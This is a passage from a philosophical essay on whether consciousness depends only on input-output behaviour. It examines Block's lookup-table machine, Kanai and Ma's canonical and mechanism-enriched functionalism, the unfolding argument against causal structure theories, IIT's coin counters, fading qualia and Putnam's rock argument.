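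The argument also works without typed conversation. Block imagines Martians whose eyes work like film cameras and send the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. A picture of 10 by 10 dots can take 2¹⁰⁰ forms, or about 10³⁰, so the number of picture sequences that a Martian could see in a lifetime is huge but finite. Programmers could in principle catalogue these sequences and store a response to each. Nobody would treat having such eyes as a reason to deny that the Martians were intelligent. A robot with similar senses could thus act in every situation as an intelligent being would, by looking up stored responses.

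### Size, time limits and chauvinism

The obvious objection is that nobody could build such a machine. If the judge had only 1,000 sentences to choose from at each of 20 turns, the tree would have 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, branches. A device that wrote a trillion replies a second would need about 3 × 10⁴⁰ years to fill them in.

A realistic test would need a far larger tree. Block considers an objector who assumes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. The tree is smaller, because the programmers write only one reply to each remark. But if the judge types half the sentences, it still has 10⁷⁵⁰ branches, more than the number of particles in the universe.

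Block replies that his argument requires only that the machine be logically possible, not that it be feasible. Behaviourists offered their view as an account of the concept of intelligence, so one possible case of the capacity without intelligence would refute it. He adds that a smaller machine might do as well as most people. The test could use Basic English, which has 850 words, and real people misread sentences, ramble and complain about the test, all of which simple tricks could imitate.

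The first reply might not work against canonical functionalism, which is not an analysis of a concept. A functionalist might hold that systems with the same profile have the same experiences only as a matter of natural law, so that a physically impossible table is no counterexample. Block discusses a similar claim about intelligence in a footnote. He thinks a link between intelligence and a capacity for sensible replies would obviously not be an ultimate law of nature. It would need an explanation, presumably that intelligence requires a certain cognitive structure and that creatures with this structure have the capacity. But then we should identify intelligence with the structure, not the capacity. Similarly, if the profile goes with experience only because no feasible system could have the profile without a certain internal organisation, then the organisation is what matters for experience.

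Daniel Dennett suggested excluding the machine differently, by requiring an intelligent system to reply sensibly without exponential growth in the resources it needs. Block answers that this is a condition on internal processing, which is what psychologism is about, so Dennett has conceded the point. Block also doubts that the condition would exclude every unintelligent system. A computer could in principle predict your replies by calculating the paths of all the particles in your body. To continue for another year, it would only have to solve the same equations again, so the resources it needs would not grow exponentially. Block thinks it would still be calculating trajectories rather than thinking.

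Another objection is that the machine works only because the test has a fixed length. Block points out that people have a limit too, since few could pass a test lasting ninety years and nobody could pass one lasting five hundred. The objector may reply that death and forgetfulness merely interfere with our capacity for language, which in itself has no limit. Block accepts that this may be so. But describing this idealisation requires separating the mechanisms of language from those of memory and motivation, and a behaviourist is not entitled to appeal to such mechanisms. A functionalist is, so this part of Block's answer does not apply to functionalism.

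He also has an answer that does carry over. If human memory could hold no more than two hundred years of conversation, the programmers might loop each conversation back to its beginning after a thousand years. The machine could then keep talking for ever without any human noticing the repetition.

The charge of chauvinism is that psychologism denies minds to anything that works differently from us. Block imagines that we trade with Martians, enjoy their films and read their journals, and only later discover that their psychological mechanisms are quite unlike ours. It would be crude to conclude that the Martians were not intelligent after all. Psychologism does not imply this, because it rules out at least one way of producing intelligent behaviour without requiring any particular way.

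Block cannot say precisely what the machine lacks. He calls it a "richness" of processing and guesses that it has something to do with applying general principles of learning and problem-solving. But he compares himself to someone who rejects a definition of life because it implies that paper clips are alive, which one can do without having a better definition.

### From intelligence to consciousness

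Block uses "intelligence" to mean the possession of thought or reason. The corresponding claim about consciousness would be that two systems with the same actual and possible behaviour could differ in what they experience, or in whether they experience anything, because of their internal processing. His argument would need a further premise to establish that claim.

One candidate is that only things that can think have experiences. This would be enough, but it is doubtful, since a newborn baby may well feel pain before it can reason.

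Another candidate is that whatever explains away the machine's apparent intelligence also explains away its apparent experiences. Suppose the Bertha tree types "My tooth hurts". The programmers stored that sentence because Bertha would say it at that point, and none of them needed to have a toothache to do so. This removes our usual reason for believing such a report, but it doesn't show that the report is false, because a system may have experiences even if its reports of them are worthless as evidence.

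The critic therefore needs to claim that experience, like thought, requires richer processing than looking up entries. Block comes close to this claim at the end of his paper, where he describes a robot whose computer works out what a certain person would do by manipulating descriptions of her psychology. He finds it "hardly obvious" that this amounts to thinking, and "still less obvious" that manipulating descriptions of her experiences amounts to having them. But this robot is a different machine from the lookup table, and Block is expressing a doubt, not offering a proof.

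### The states of a table

The parity device shows that functionalists cannot dismiss the problem of lookup tables by saying that functionalism is about internal states and a table has none.

Kanai and Ma distinguish two kinds of lookup table in their May 2026 paper. A simple table pairs each current input with an output. It cannot match the parity device, because it would show the same word after every 1, whereas the device shows "odd" after 1 and "even" after 11. A larger table, with an entry for every history of inputs, can match the device.

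Suppose the larger table covers every history of up to 20 inputs, which takes 2²¹ − 1, or 2,097,151, entries. A device that uses the table has to keep its place. It starts at the entry for the empty history. If it is at the entry for history u and receives input i, it moves to the entry for ui and displays the word it finds there:

δ(u, i) = ui

o(u) = B(u)

The entries are therefore states, and the moves from one entry to the next are transitions. Likewise, the Bertha tree's state is its place in the conversation, its input is the judge's next sentence, and its output is the stored reply.

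We also have to decide what happens when the parity table runs out. Suppose the display goes blank at the 21st input and stays blank. Kanai and Ma's construction merges two entries only if they have the same future outputs. Entries are therefore equivalent if their histories have the same length and the same parity, but not if they differ in either. Length matters because the display will go blank in 16 more inputs after a history of five, but in 15 more after a history of six.

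| Inputs received | Entries | States after merging |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| each length from 3 to 19 | 8 to 524,288 | 2 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2 |
| Total | 2,097,151 | 41 |

The canonical structure has 41 live states, plus one for the blank display. It has more than two because the table tracks parity and also counts down to its end. The table is functionally the same as a parity device that wears out at the 21st input, but not as one that keeps working. Likewise, a Bertha tree that lasts an hour could match only a Bertha who would fall silent after an hour.

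If the table has an entry for every finite history, it never runs out. It then has infinitely many entries but only two residual behaviours, so merging leaves exactly two states, Even and Odd.

A finite table can achieve the same result if it loops, like Block's thousand-year conversations. Suppose that when the device has reached an entry for 20 inputs and receives another, it returns to the entry for the empty history if the number of 1s is now even, and to the entry for the history 1 if it is odd. This table still has 2,097,151 entries, but it gives the right answer forever. Removing the duplication reduces it, too, to exactly two states, which gives the original parity device.

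The unbounded table also fits machines with more states than the canonical structure. One example is the four-state parity machine, with states a, b, c and d, which keeps an unused record of the 0s. If it starts in a, its input history determines its state. We can therefore sort the table's entries into four groups, by whether the history contains an even or odd number of 0s and an even or odd number of 1s. Inputs move the table between groups exactly as they move the machine between states. If being at some entry in a group can count as being in a functional state, the table realises the four-state machine as well as the two-state one.

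By the same method, we could pair each total state of Aunt Bertha with a group of entries in her tree, provided that she is deterministic and the typed remarks are her only inputs. But the tree lacks separate parts that act on one another. When Bertha has a headache but answers "I'm quite well, dear", her pain and her good manners both contribute to the reply, whereas in the tree the reply is simply stored in an entry.

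A functionalist might exclude the tree on these grounds. Block himself suggests that some symbol-manipulating systems are unintelligent because the causal relations among their states do not mirror those among ours. But a canonical functionalist cannot use this argument if the interface contains only outward inputs and outputs, because the canonical construction leaves out every difference in causal relations that does not change the outputs.

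### The charge

The argument that canonical functionalism is a kind of behaviourism is short:

1. If two systems have the same complete profile, their starting states have the same future behaviour.
2. If two states have the same future behaviour, they are alike in consciousness.
3. Therefore, if two systems have the same complete profile, their starting states are alike in consciousness.

Line 1 is true by definition, and line 2, when read as including experience itself, is the premise that Kanai and Ma add to their mathematics. The same reasoning applies to the states that the two systems reach after any shared history.

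Although the theorem is not strictly needed, it shows that the canonical structure of states and transitions cannot distinguish two systems with the same complete profile, because the profile fixes that structure.

Line 3 contradicts psychologism about consciousness. So does dispositional behaviourism, which holds that two systems with all the same dispositions have all the same mental states. Both theories rule out a difference in experience between any two systems with the same profile over everything they could sense and do. For example, if Bertha and a robot version of her tree have the same profile, and Bertha is in pain after a certain history, both theories imply that the robot is in pain after that history too.

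The two theories could still disagree about which profiles belong to conscious systems, since neither the premise nor the theorem settles this, but dispositional behaviourists can also disagree about that among themselves.

The charge is about what canonical functionalism implies, not whether the theory is true, so even someone who believed that the table was conscious could make it. The further premise about richness of processing is needed only to turn the charge into a refutation.

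### Replies to the charge

Kanai and Ma point out that their theory covers possible as well as actual behaviour, but this separates it only from the crudest behaviourism. It does not help with lookup tables, because Block included possible behaviour in his definition of psychologism, and his machine stores a reply to anything the judge might have typed.

For the same reason, Kanai and Ma's claim that their theory is not committed to treating "every behavioral duplicate" as conscious needs qualifying. The theory is committed to treating a system as conscious if it matches a conscious being after every possible history over the interface that matters, though not if it matches only on some occasions or only over a narrow interface.

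A more promising reply is that behaviourists describe the whole organism, whereas a canonical functionalist assigns a profile to each internal state. But a state's profile is just how the system would respond to further inputs, given those it has already received, and a behaviourist can describe this as what the system is *now* disposed to do. Behaviourists can accept that dispositions change. A patient man can become irritable, and a parity device that starts in Even becomes disposed, after receiving one 1, to answer "even" to the next 1.

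These states are also states of the whole system at a moment. The man who wants an ice cream cone but suspects that the one in front of him contains axle grease is in a single total state, whose profile reflects the want and the suspicion together. The Ramsey-Lewis definition gave each of them its own variable, which was the functionalist's advantage over the behaviourist. Merging total states by their future outputs does not separate the two. A functionalist could look for the want and the suspicion as patterns within the canonical structure, but a behaviourist could look for the same patterns in the profile, which contains the same information.

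Canonical states are physically real, and Kanai and Ma insist that a physical system must actually go through the transitions. Behaviourists, as Block reads them, usually mean "pure dispositions", which do not have causal roles in any straightforward sense. So Ryle and the functionalist really disagree about what it is to be in a state.

That disagreement doesn't affect the verdict on lookup tables. The machine's place on its tape is a physical state, and it would reply differently if it were at another place. Block compares the machine with a two-way radio, which also produces sensible replies, but only because someone at the other end hears the questions and thinks of the answers. The tree's programmers never see what the judge types, so the capacity to reply belongs to the machine itself. The functionalist and Ryle would reach different verdicts only about a system whose dispositions had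 no physical basis. A behaviourist who relies on capacities instead of pure dispositions may require a physical basis too.

The remaining option is to accept that a lookup table could be conscious. Kanai and Ma explain that a large enough table could have the same canonical structure as a conscious system. If canonical structure is all that matters to consciousness, nobody can deny that such a table is conscious merely because it is a table. Anyone who denies it has to name a further property that the table lacks. Kanai and Ma reason the same way about John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. If the whole room had the complete counterfactual organisation of someone who understands Chinese, a committed functionalist would have to credit it with the same functional property. Kanai and Ma describe these verdicts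 as conditional and say that they do not endorse the claim that lookup tables are conscious.

A functionalist who does accept that a lookup table is conscious is not being absurd. Nobody has met a system with 10⁶⁰ branches, and our reactions to strange systems are a poor guide. Block had once argued against functionalism by imagining a robot that an army of people controls from outside. William Lycan replied that someone shrunk to the size of a molecule inside a brain might find it just as absurd that the particles bouncing around her amounted to an experience. Block grants that such intuitions are too easy to manipulate to stand on their own, but he trusts his intuition about the lookup machine more because he can trace it to the extreme simplicity of the machine's processing. This defence is fair for intelligence but weaker for experience, because we know much less about what kind of processing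 experience requires.

A functionalist can consistently accept the lookup table, but doing so does not answer the charge of behaviourism. Block describes functionalists who say they would not think their best friend any less intelligent if he turned out to have a network of little men in his head, because internal differences that never affect actual or possible behaviour are irrelevant. A dispositional behaviourist would say the same about the table. To disagree with her, a functionalist has to find something internal that matters even when all actual and possible behaviour is identical.

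### "Shallow functionalism"

In September 2026, Chandaria and colleagues published a classification that helps show where canonical functionalism stands. They sort theories of consciousness by the coarsest description of a system that still retains everything relevant to its experience. They start with the vision scientist David Marr's three levels: what function a system computes, what algorithm it uses, and how its physical parts carry out the algorithm.

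On this scheme, analytic behaviourists hold that consciousness depends only on the mapping from inputs to outputs. Computational functionalists hold that it depends on the algorithm, so two systems that compute the same function by different algorithms could differ in consciousness. Chandaria and colleagues call analytic behaviourism a "shallow functionalism" because it too defines mental states by their functions, but only those that appear in behaviour.

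The two-state parity device, the four-state machine and the looped table all map input histories to the same outputs, but they use different procedures. Canonical functionalism groups them together, so by this test it belongs on the same level as behaviourism, despite its name and its use of states and transitions.

The two views still differ. Chandaria and colleagues describe analytic behaviourism as a theory of what mental words mean, one that reduces talk of consciousness to talk of behaviour. Kanai and Ma offer no such translation, and they do not claim that whatever acts conscious is conscious. But canonical functionalism shares behaviourism's claim that nothing beneath the input-output mapping can make a difference to experience. If behaviourism is a shallow kind of functionalism, a theory can be both functionalist and behaviourist, so Kanai and Ma's use of the word "functional" does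 not rebut the charge of behaviourism.

### Kanai and Ma's change of position

By June 2026, Kanai and Ma had accepted much of this criticism. They now call canonical functionalism a "behavioral boundary case" of a wider view, intrinsic computational functionalism, which holds that consciousness depends on computation that a system carries out through its own physical organisation. The boundary is where the system receives inputs and produces outputs. They still regard the theorem as valid, and the verdict on tables as "logically coherent" within the original framework. But they think that comparing systems at the boundary probably misses differences between internal mechanisms that matter for consciousness, and that it makes tables "too easily equivalent" to other systems.

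In May, Kanai and Ma had already allowed a theorist to enrich the interface if she thought that causal integration, metabolism or responses to internal intervention were relevant. Enrichment was optional, and anyone who denied that a complete table was conscious had to explain what the table lacked. In June, they made internal mechanisms a required part of the structure. A table that merely stores the right outputs no longer qualifies, because it must also reproduce the original system's responses to internal interventions.

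Kanai and Ma also write that two systems with indistinguishable behaviour and self-reports may still differ in experience, if they differ in an internal structure that matters to consciousness. If this claim covers possible as well as actual behaviour, it allows for exactly the cases that psychologism about consciousness describes.

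## Internal transitions that inputs and outputs do not show

Kanai and Ma's revised theory compares what happens inside systems as well as their inputs and outputs. They explain it with a machine that has two internal parts, x and y, each of which holds a 0 or a 1. At each step the machine receives an input u, also 0 or 1, and updates both parts at once:

x′ = y

y′ = x XOR u

The new value of x is the old value of y. XOR ("exclusive or") gives 1 if exactly one of its two terms is 1, and 0 otherwise. So y takes the old value of x if the input is 0, and the opposite value if the input is 1. The output is always the current value of x.

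| State (x, y) | Output | Next state after input 0 | Next state after input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |

If the machine starts in (1, 0) and every input is 0, it alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1), and its first four outputs are 1, 0, 1, 0. Suppose an experimenter holds y at 0 throughout. At the first step, x still takes a 0 from y. The rule would have set y to 1, but the experimenter keeps it at 0, so x takes another 0 at each of the next two steps. The outputs are 1, 0, 0, 0.

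Canonical functionalism would treat this machine's four states as distinct, because each gives a different pair of present and next outputs. The present output is x, and the next will be y whatever the next input is, so someone who sees only the outputs can work out both values. But the outputs do not show whether the machine stores x and y in two separate parts.

### Three machines with the same outputs

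Kanai and Ma compare three ways of building the machine. One, the recurrent machine, has two registers (small memory cells), x and y, and overwrites both at every step. It is recurrent because x influences y, which in turn influences x.

The unfolded copy replaces the loop with a separate pair of components, x_t and y_t, for each step t from 0 to some limit T. Each pair feeds the next, and no later step changes an earlier value. If T is 3, the copy has eight components. If it starts in (1, 0) and every input is 0, x₀ to x₃ hold 1, 0, 1, 0, and y₀ to y₃ hold 0, 1, 0, 1.

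The last machine is a table that stores an output for every input history, like the large parity table.

According to Kanai and Ma, all three have the same canonical structure. But the unfolded copy, like the finite parity table, can handle only a limited number of inputs. Unless its row of components is endless, it has none after step T, so it matches the recurrent machine only over histories of up to T inputs.

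The three machines differ more obviously when an experimenter changes their internal states. In the recurrent machine, a single register holds y at every step, so she needs to clamp only that register. In the unfolded copy, she would have to set y₀, y₁, y₂ and the rest. The table stores only outputs, so no part of it holds y.

### The mechanism-enriched structure

To capture such differences, Kanai and Ma enlarge the interface. The admissible interventions, A, now include operations on internal parts, such as clamping y. The admissible readings, J, can include the values of internal parts, separately or together, as well as the output. Each state s then has a role:

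ρ_s(a, w, j) = the sequence of readings j that would follow if the system were in state s, someone applied intervention a, and the inputs w arrived

Two states are equivalent if they have the same role:

s ~ t if and only if ρ_s(a, w, j) = ρ_t(a, w, j) for every a, w and j

The mechanism-enriched structure consists of the reachable states, merged according to this stricter test, and their transitions, interventions and readings. If the only interventions are ordinary inputs and the only reading is the output, this structure is the same as the old canonical structure.

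Sometimes the enlarged interface separates states that used to merge. For example, reading the four-state parity machine's unused record of the 0s would distinguish a from b. The XOR machine's four states were already distinct, so the enlarged interface adds only new transitions between them, such as the one from (0, 1) to (0, 0) when y is set to 0.

Two systems match if we can pair their states, inputs, interventions and readings one to one, so that paired interventions on paired states give paired results. Kanai and Ma also require the states and parts to be real causal divisions of each system, rather than groupings that exist only in an observer's code. They prove that if a property of experience depends only on this structure, any two matching systems share it. They acknowledge that the proof follows almost immediately from the definitions, so the controversial part is the assumption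 that the property depends only on this structure.

Exact matching would be too strict for brains, which are noisy and never quite alike. It would also bring back Block and Fodor's problem about the two people who say "damn" and "darn". Kanai and Ma therefore propose an approximate version, in which a small difference in structure makes at most a proportionally small difference in experience. They assume that experience is stable in this way and do not claim to have shown it.

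### Does the unfolded copy really differ?

Kanai and Ma conclude that the recurrent machine and the unfolded copy have different mechanism-enriched structures, because an experimenter can clamp the register for y with a single sustained intervention in the recurrent machine but has to coordinate several interventions in the copy to match it.

The run that gave 1, 0, 0, 0 doesn't show this, because setting y₁ alone to 0 would produce the same outputs. The copy would then be in the equivalent of (0, 0) and would stay there while the inputs are 0. A difference appears only if the second input is 1.

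| Inputs | No intervention | y set to 0 once, after the first input | y held at 0 throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |

In the second row, the experimenter can make the copy give the same outputs as the clamped recurrent machine, but only by setting y₂ as well as y₁. Whether the two machines match therefore depends on whether setting a group of components can count as one intervention.

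Any intervention that sets y at one particular step has an exact counterpart in the copy. Kanai and Ma's own list of interventions for this example has a separate intervention on y for each step. The mismatch arises only when they add the sustained clamp and require its counterpart to act on a single component.

They cannot easily insist on this, because elsewhere in the same paper they argue that "a unit need not be a physical element" and may be a combination of several. By that standard, the row from y₀ to y_T might be one unit spread out in space. *From Maps to Metabolism* makes a general objection of this kind to theories that ground computation in physical mechanisms: the physical facts alone do not determine how to divide a system into states or where to draw its boundary.

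A better reason for saying that the machines differ is that the copy keeps a record of the past, because nothing overwrites its components. Suppose both machines start in (1, 0). The inputs 0, 0, 0 and the inputs 1, 0, 1 both leave the recurrent machine in (0, 1), so nobody could tell from its registers which inputs it had received. In the copy, y₁ still holds 1 after the inputs 0, 0, 0, but 0 after the inputs 1, 0, 1. No coordination of interventions removes this difference. It could still be irrelevant to experience, since no later step uses the old value. Kanai and Ma leave open whether having a persistent part for y matters to consciousness.

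Their case against the table is stronger. An experimenter can imitate a single change to y by moving the table to a different entry. From (1, 0), an input of 0 leads to (0, 1) and an input of 1 leads to (0, 0), so moving from the entry for input 0 to the entry for input 1 has the same effect on later outputs as setting y to 0. But the right move depends on the table's current entry, and the experimenter would have to work it out from the XOR rule. The table has no part that the experimenter could hold at 0 while the rest of the process continued.

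### The unfolding argument

The unfolded copy comes from a dispute about whether consciousness requires feedback. In *The Unfolding Argument*, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) object to what they call causal structure theories, on which a system is conscious if its parts interact in the right way. Two examples are Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory and integrated information theory (IIT). On Lamme's theory, the first sweep of signals through the visual system is unconscious, and experience begins when higher areas send signals back. IIT measures how much of a system's causal structure would be lost if the system were divided into separate parts. This measure is zero for every feedforward system (one in which influence never runs in a loop), so according to IIT no such system is conscious.

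The argument has four premises:

1. Scientists study consciousness through physical measurements that depend on people's reports of what they experience.
2. For any recurrent system, some feedforward system has the same input-output function, and the reverse is also true.
3. No experiment can distinguish two systems with the same input-output function unless it measures brain activity or other internal workings.
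4. Scientists cannot assume in advance that a kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because they are trying to find out how brain activity is related to consciousness.

Causal structure theorists then face a dilemma. If they accept that the feedforward system may be conscious, their theory is false. If they deny it, no experiment could support their denial, and Doerig and colleagues conclude that the theory is no longer scientific.

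The second premise relies on theorems showing that both kinds of neural network can approximate any input-output function as closely as one likes, although the feedforward network often needs many more neurons. Hanson and Walker (2020), in *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*, mention another method, Krohn-Rhodes decomposition, which rebuilds a finite machine as a cascade of simpler machines, with influence running only from each machine to the next. Because the simpler machines keep their own states, a cascade need not be limited to a fixed number of steps.

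Doerig and colleagues illustrate the dilemma with an imaginary operation. Surgeons replace the recurrent areas that process sound in a patient's brain with a feedforward implant, which sends the same signals to the rest of the brain. The patient still says that the drizzle of the rain is music to her ears, and she gives the same answers as before in every experiment on hearing. A causal structure theorist who thinks her experience of sound has changed or disappeared cannot cite anything she says or does as evidence.

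One reply is to reject the fourth premise. Researchers can find out which brain processes accompany experience in people whose reports they trust, then use those processes as evidence about doubtful cases, as much of medicine does. But Doerig and colleagues suggest that feedback might accompany experience without being necessary for it, because a recurrent network can do the same work as a feedforward one with fewer neurons, and space in the skull is limited. All human brains are recurrent, so studies of people cannot easily distinguish this explanation from the theory that experience requires feedback.

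Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, argue that the problem extends far beyond IIT. Many systems could give the same reports while differing greatly inside, so the problem affects any theory that predicts experience from internal measurements and tests those predictions against reports. If the measurements and reports can vary independently, some possible system already falsifies the theory, and if they cannot, the theory quickly becomes unfalsifiable. They take this as a reason to reconsider how scientists test theories of consciousness.

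IIT's supporters accept that recurrent and feedforward systems can behave alike, but they hold that only the recurrent ones are conscious. They start from what they regard as undeniable features of experience, such as its unity, and work out what a physical system must be like to have them. In *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) reply that if experience can vary without affecting anything measurable, reports of experience are not trustworthy, and IIT undermines itself by taking its starting points from such reports.

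Kanai and Ma instead reply that unfolding preserves only what happens at a system's boundary, and that interventions on internal parts would reveal the difference. Doerig and colleagues had partly anticipated this by treating brain stimulation through implanted electrodes as just another input.

Suppose we treat "hold y at 0" as an input to the recurrent XOR machine, and the values of x and y as outputs. An engineer could then build a feedforward circuit, with an extra input line for the clamp, that calculates what the XOR machine would do when clamped. Over any fixed number of steps, the circuit would give the correct values of x and y after every intervention, even though nothing inside it had been clamped. A larger lookup table could do the same.

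A mechanism-enriched profile is still vulnerable to unfolding if it is only a longer list of "would" statements. To avoid this, Kanai and Ma also need their requirement that interventions act on real parts of the system and that these parts help produce what it does. A dispositional behaviourist could accept the longer list, but this requirement concerns how the system produces its responses, which she wanted to leave out.

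The requirement also puts them at odds with Doerig and colleagues, who think functionalists escape the unfolding argument by describing consciousness "in terms of what it does, and not how it does it". Their example is global workspace theory, which holds that a content is conscious when the brain makes it available to many different processes. They sketch a feedforward network that makes a content widely available without any feedback, by carrying it from layer to layer so that other networks can use it at any stage. But they add that a workspace theorist who considers feedback itself essential has a causal structure theory and faces the unfolding argument. The same would be true of Kanai and Ma if they decided that a persistent recurrent part was essential.

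### Three coin counters

A functionalist might try to avoid arguments about parts by requiring two systems to have the same complete set of state transitions, with no merging. An example in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022) shows how much this requirement would leave out.

Three counters could each operate a tollbooth. Each has three units that can be on or off, which gives it eight possible total states. A coin moves the counter to its next state, and without a coin it stays in the same state. The eighth coin turns on the output, which opens the gate, and the count starts again. The three counters have the same input-output function and the same diagram of transitions between total states. Canonical functionalism would count all eight states as distinct, because each is a different number of coins away from opening the gate.

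The counters differ in the pattern of units that stands for each number and in the connections that produce the patterns. The two simpler counters below show how this is possible. They count to four with only two units, A and B, where 1 means on and 0 means off.

| Coins received | One-way counter (A, B) | Looped counter (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
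| 3 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

In the one-way counter, each coin switches A, and also switches B if A was on, so A affects B but B never affects A. In the looped counter, each coin sets B to the old value of A and A to the opposite of the old value of B, so each affects the other. Both counters cycle through four states. If somebody holds A off while B is on, B stays on in the one-way counter however many coins arrive, but in the looped counter the next coin turns B off.

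The one-way counter is a better test of internal causation than the unfolded copy. It never runs out, its units persist from one step to the next, and it keeps no extra record of the past. It still responds differently to interventions, because its units depend on one another in a different way.

Albantakis and colleagues use two measures to compare their three-unit counters. The first, φₛ, is zero if dividing a system at its weakest point would cost it none of its causal power over itself. The second, Φ, adds up the causal relationships within a system and is supposed to correspond to the amount of experience. The published version of *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* gives these results for the state that follows the first coin:

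| Counter | φₛ | How the units group together | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | one whole | 21.01 |
| 2 | 2 | one whole | 3.64 |
| 3 | 0 | three smaller systems | low for each |

Counter 3 divides because one of its units affects the other two but they do not affect it. Albantakis and colleagues conclude that the three counters do the same thing but differ in what they are, and that by IIT's standards they would not have the same experience.

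Only someone who accepts IIT has to agree about the experience, but the point about causation doesn't depend on the theory, as the two smaller counters show. A functionalist who compares only total states has to treat all three tollbooth counters as alike. One who uses the mechanism-enriched structure can distinguish them if interventions on single units are allowed.

### How much internal detail is still functional?

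*No Substitute for Functionalism* (Ganesh, 2021) distinguishes two levels of description. At Level 1, we identify states only by their relations to one another and to inputs and outputs. At Level 2, we also describe how the system's parts encode those states. The coin counters are the same at Level 1 but differ at Level 2.

Ganesh thinks Level 1 is closer to what functionalists originally meant. If a theory treats two encodings differently because only one involves feedback, he would rather call it a feedback theory of consciousness. He relates this to an older dispute between role functionalists, who identify pain with being in some state that plays the role of pain, and realiser functionalists, who identify pain with the particular state that plays that role. He leans towards role functionalism.

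Ganesh also argues that Level 1 theories escape Kleiner and Hoel's argument. If a change inside a system leaves all its inputs and outputs the same, the new internal states are functionally equivalent to the old ones, so a Level 1 theory makes the same prediction about experience. The theorem about canonical structures relies on much the same reasoning. Level 1 theories escape the argument because they imply that internal differences make no difference to experience if they leave inputs and outputs unchanged. This implication also led to the charge of behaviourism.

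A functionalist can ask for more than Level 1 without mentioning any particular material. A Ramsey-Lewis definition could include parts as well as states. For example, it could say that there are parts P and Q such that P takes its next value from Q, Q takes its next value from P and the input, and holding Q at 0 has certain effects. Silicon switches, nerve cells or water valves might all fit this description. Like Kanai and Ma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) ask for internal detail. In *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness*, they take functionalism as their working hypothesis and still expect a complete theory to specify the processes that carry out the relevant functions.

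The view stops being functionalism if only one material could meet its requirements, or if those requirements include so much physical detail that only a physical duplicate could meet them. Kanai and Ma reject the demand for a duplicate, but they would include metabolism, electromagnetic fields or energy flow in the structure if any of these turned out to matter to consciousness. Even a biologist who thinks that only living things are conscious could therefore accept their framework and add metabolism to the structure.

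Kanai and Ma would ask the biologist what metabolism contributes and whether anything else could do the same. If so, the theory is still functionalist. But if nothing else could, because the chemistry itself matters, then calling metabolism part of the "organisation" would make the theory functionalist only in name.

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a borderline case of functionalism. It describes units by how they affect one another, so its mathematics does not require them to be nerve cells. But it identifies experience with a causal structure, whatever that structure enables the system to do, and its supporters infer that ordinary computers would experience little or nothing even if they behaved exactly like us. Kanai and Ma disagree with these supporters partly about which level of a system matters. On their account, IIT treats a computer's hardware elements as its units and allows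 a system to be conscious at only one level of detail. They accept that a simulated brain might have the right organisation at a higher level, whatever the hardware is doing.

### Fading and absent qualia

Chalmers argued in 1995 that organisation at the right level guarantees experience. Suppose surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to their neighbours just as the neurons did. Her behaviour never changes. If she has no experience by the end, her experience either vanished when surgeons replaced a single neuron, which seems arbitrary, or faded. Halfway through the fading, she might look at a bright red apple, experience only a dull pink, and sincerely insist that she was seeing bright red. Chalmers finds it implausible that someone whose reasoning and attention are sound could be so mistaken about her own qualia (the felt qualities of her experience), and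 he concludes that systems with the same fine-grained organisation have the same experiences.

A critic can answer that the chips would make her say "bright red" whether or not her experience had faded, so her sincerity is no evidence that it hadn't. Chalmers's argument also needs some limit on the size of the replacements. The patient with the feedforward hearing implant notices no change either, although the implant is organised quite differently from the tissue it replaced. If failing to notice a change were enough to show that her experience was preserved, surgeons could preserve it while replacing larger and larger regions, until a lookup table ran her whole body. Defenders of fine-grained organisation might reply that the larger replacements remove the processes by which she forms judgements about her experience, leaving no rational person to be mistaken.

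Block argued in 1978 that functional organisation is not sufficient for consciousness. In one of his examples, the people of China communicate by radio with one another and with an artificial body, and for an hour they jointly reproduce a person's functional organisation. Each of them has experiences, but it seems doubtful that the nation as a whole also has an experience of its own, such as a toothache. If it doesn't, a system can have a person's functional organisation without having qualia.

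Kanai and Ma reply that many such systems would not really have the right organisation, for instance because their internal interactions would be too sparse in time. They add that if a system did have the right organisation, its strangeness would not be an argument against its being conscious.

Chalmers's gradual replacement can also produce a version of Block's nation, if people with radios replace the woman's neurons one by one and somehow work as fast. Readers who find fading qualia incredible will conclude that the nation is conscious, while those who are sure it feels nothing will conclude that the woman's experience must have faded or vanished along the way, however odd it would be for her not to notice.

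## Whether responses that never happen can matter to experience

Suppose a woman has a toothache for five minutes. Canonical functionalism identifies her state by what she would do after every possible series of inputs, and the mechanism-enriched theory adds what would follow if somebody interfered with her brain. Hardly any of these possible events occur during the five minutes, and it is hard to see how the ones that never occur could help to make her tooth hurt.

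The difficulty, as Klein (2008) puts it in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, is that consciousness depends on activity, while computation depends on structure, which includes what a system's parts would do if things went differently. Functionalists can't ignore these unrealised possibilities, because almost anything would then count as having the organisation of a mind.

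### A rock that matches an automaton

Putnam, who proposed the machine version of functionalism in 1967, argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical system realises every finite automaton. Chalmers (1996) reconstructs the argument and replies to it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*

Take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07, and an automaton that has no inputs and alternates between two states, A and B. Radiation and gravity from outside keep altering the rock slightly, so Putnam assumed that it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. Let s₁ be the range of physical states it passes through in the first minute, s₂ the range for the second minute, and so on up to s₇. Now define two broader states:

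a = s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇

b = s₂ or s₄ or s₆

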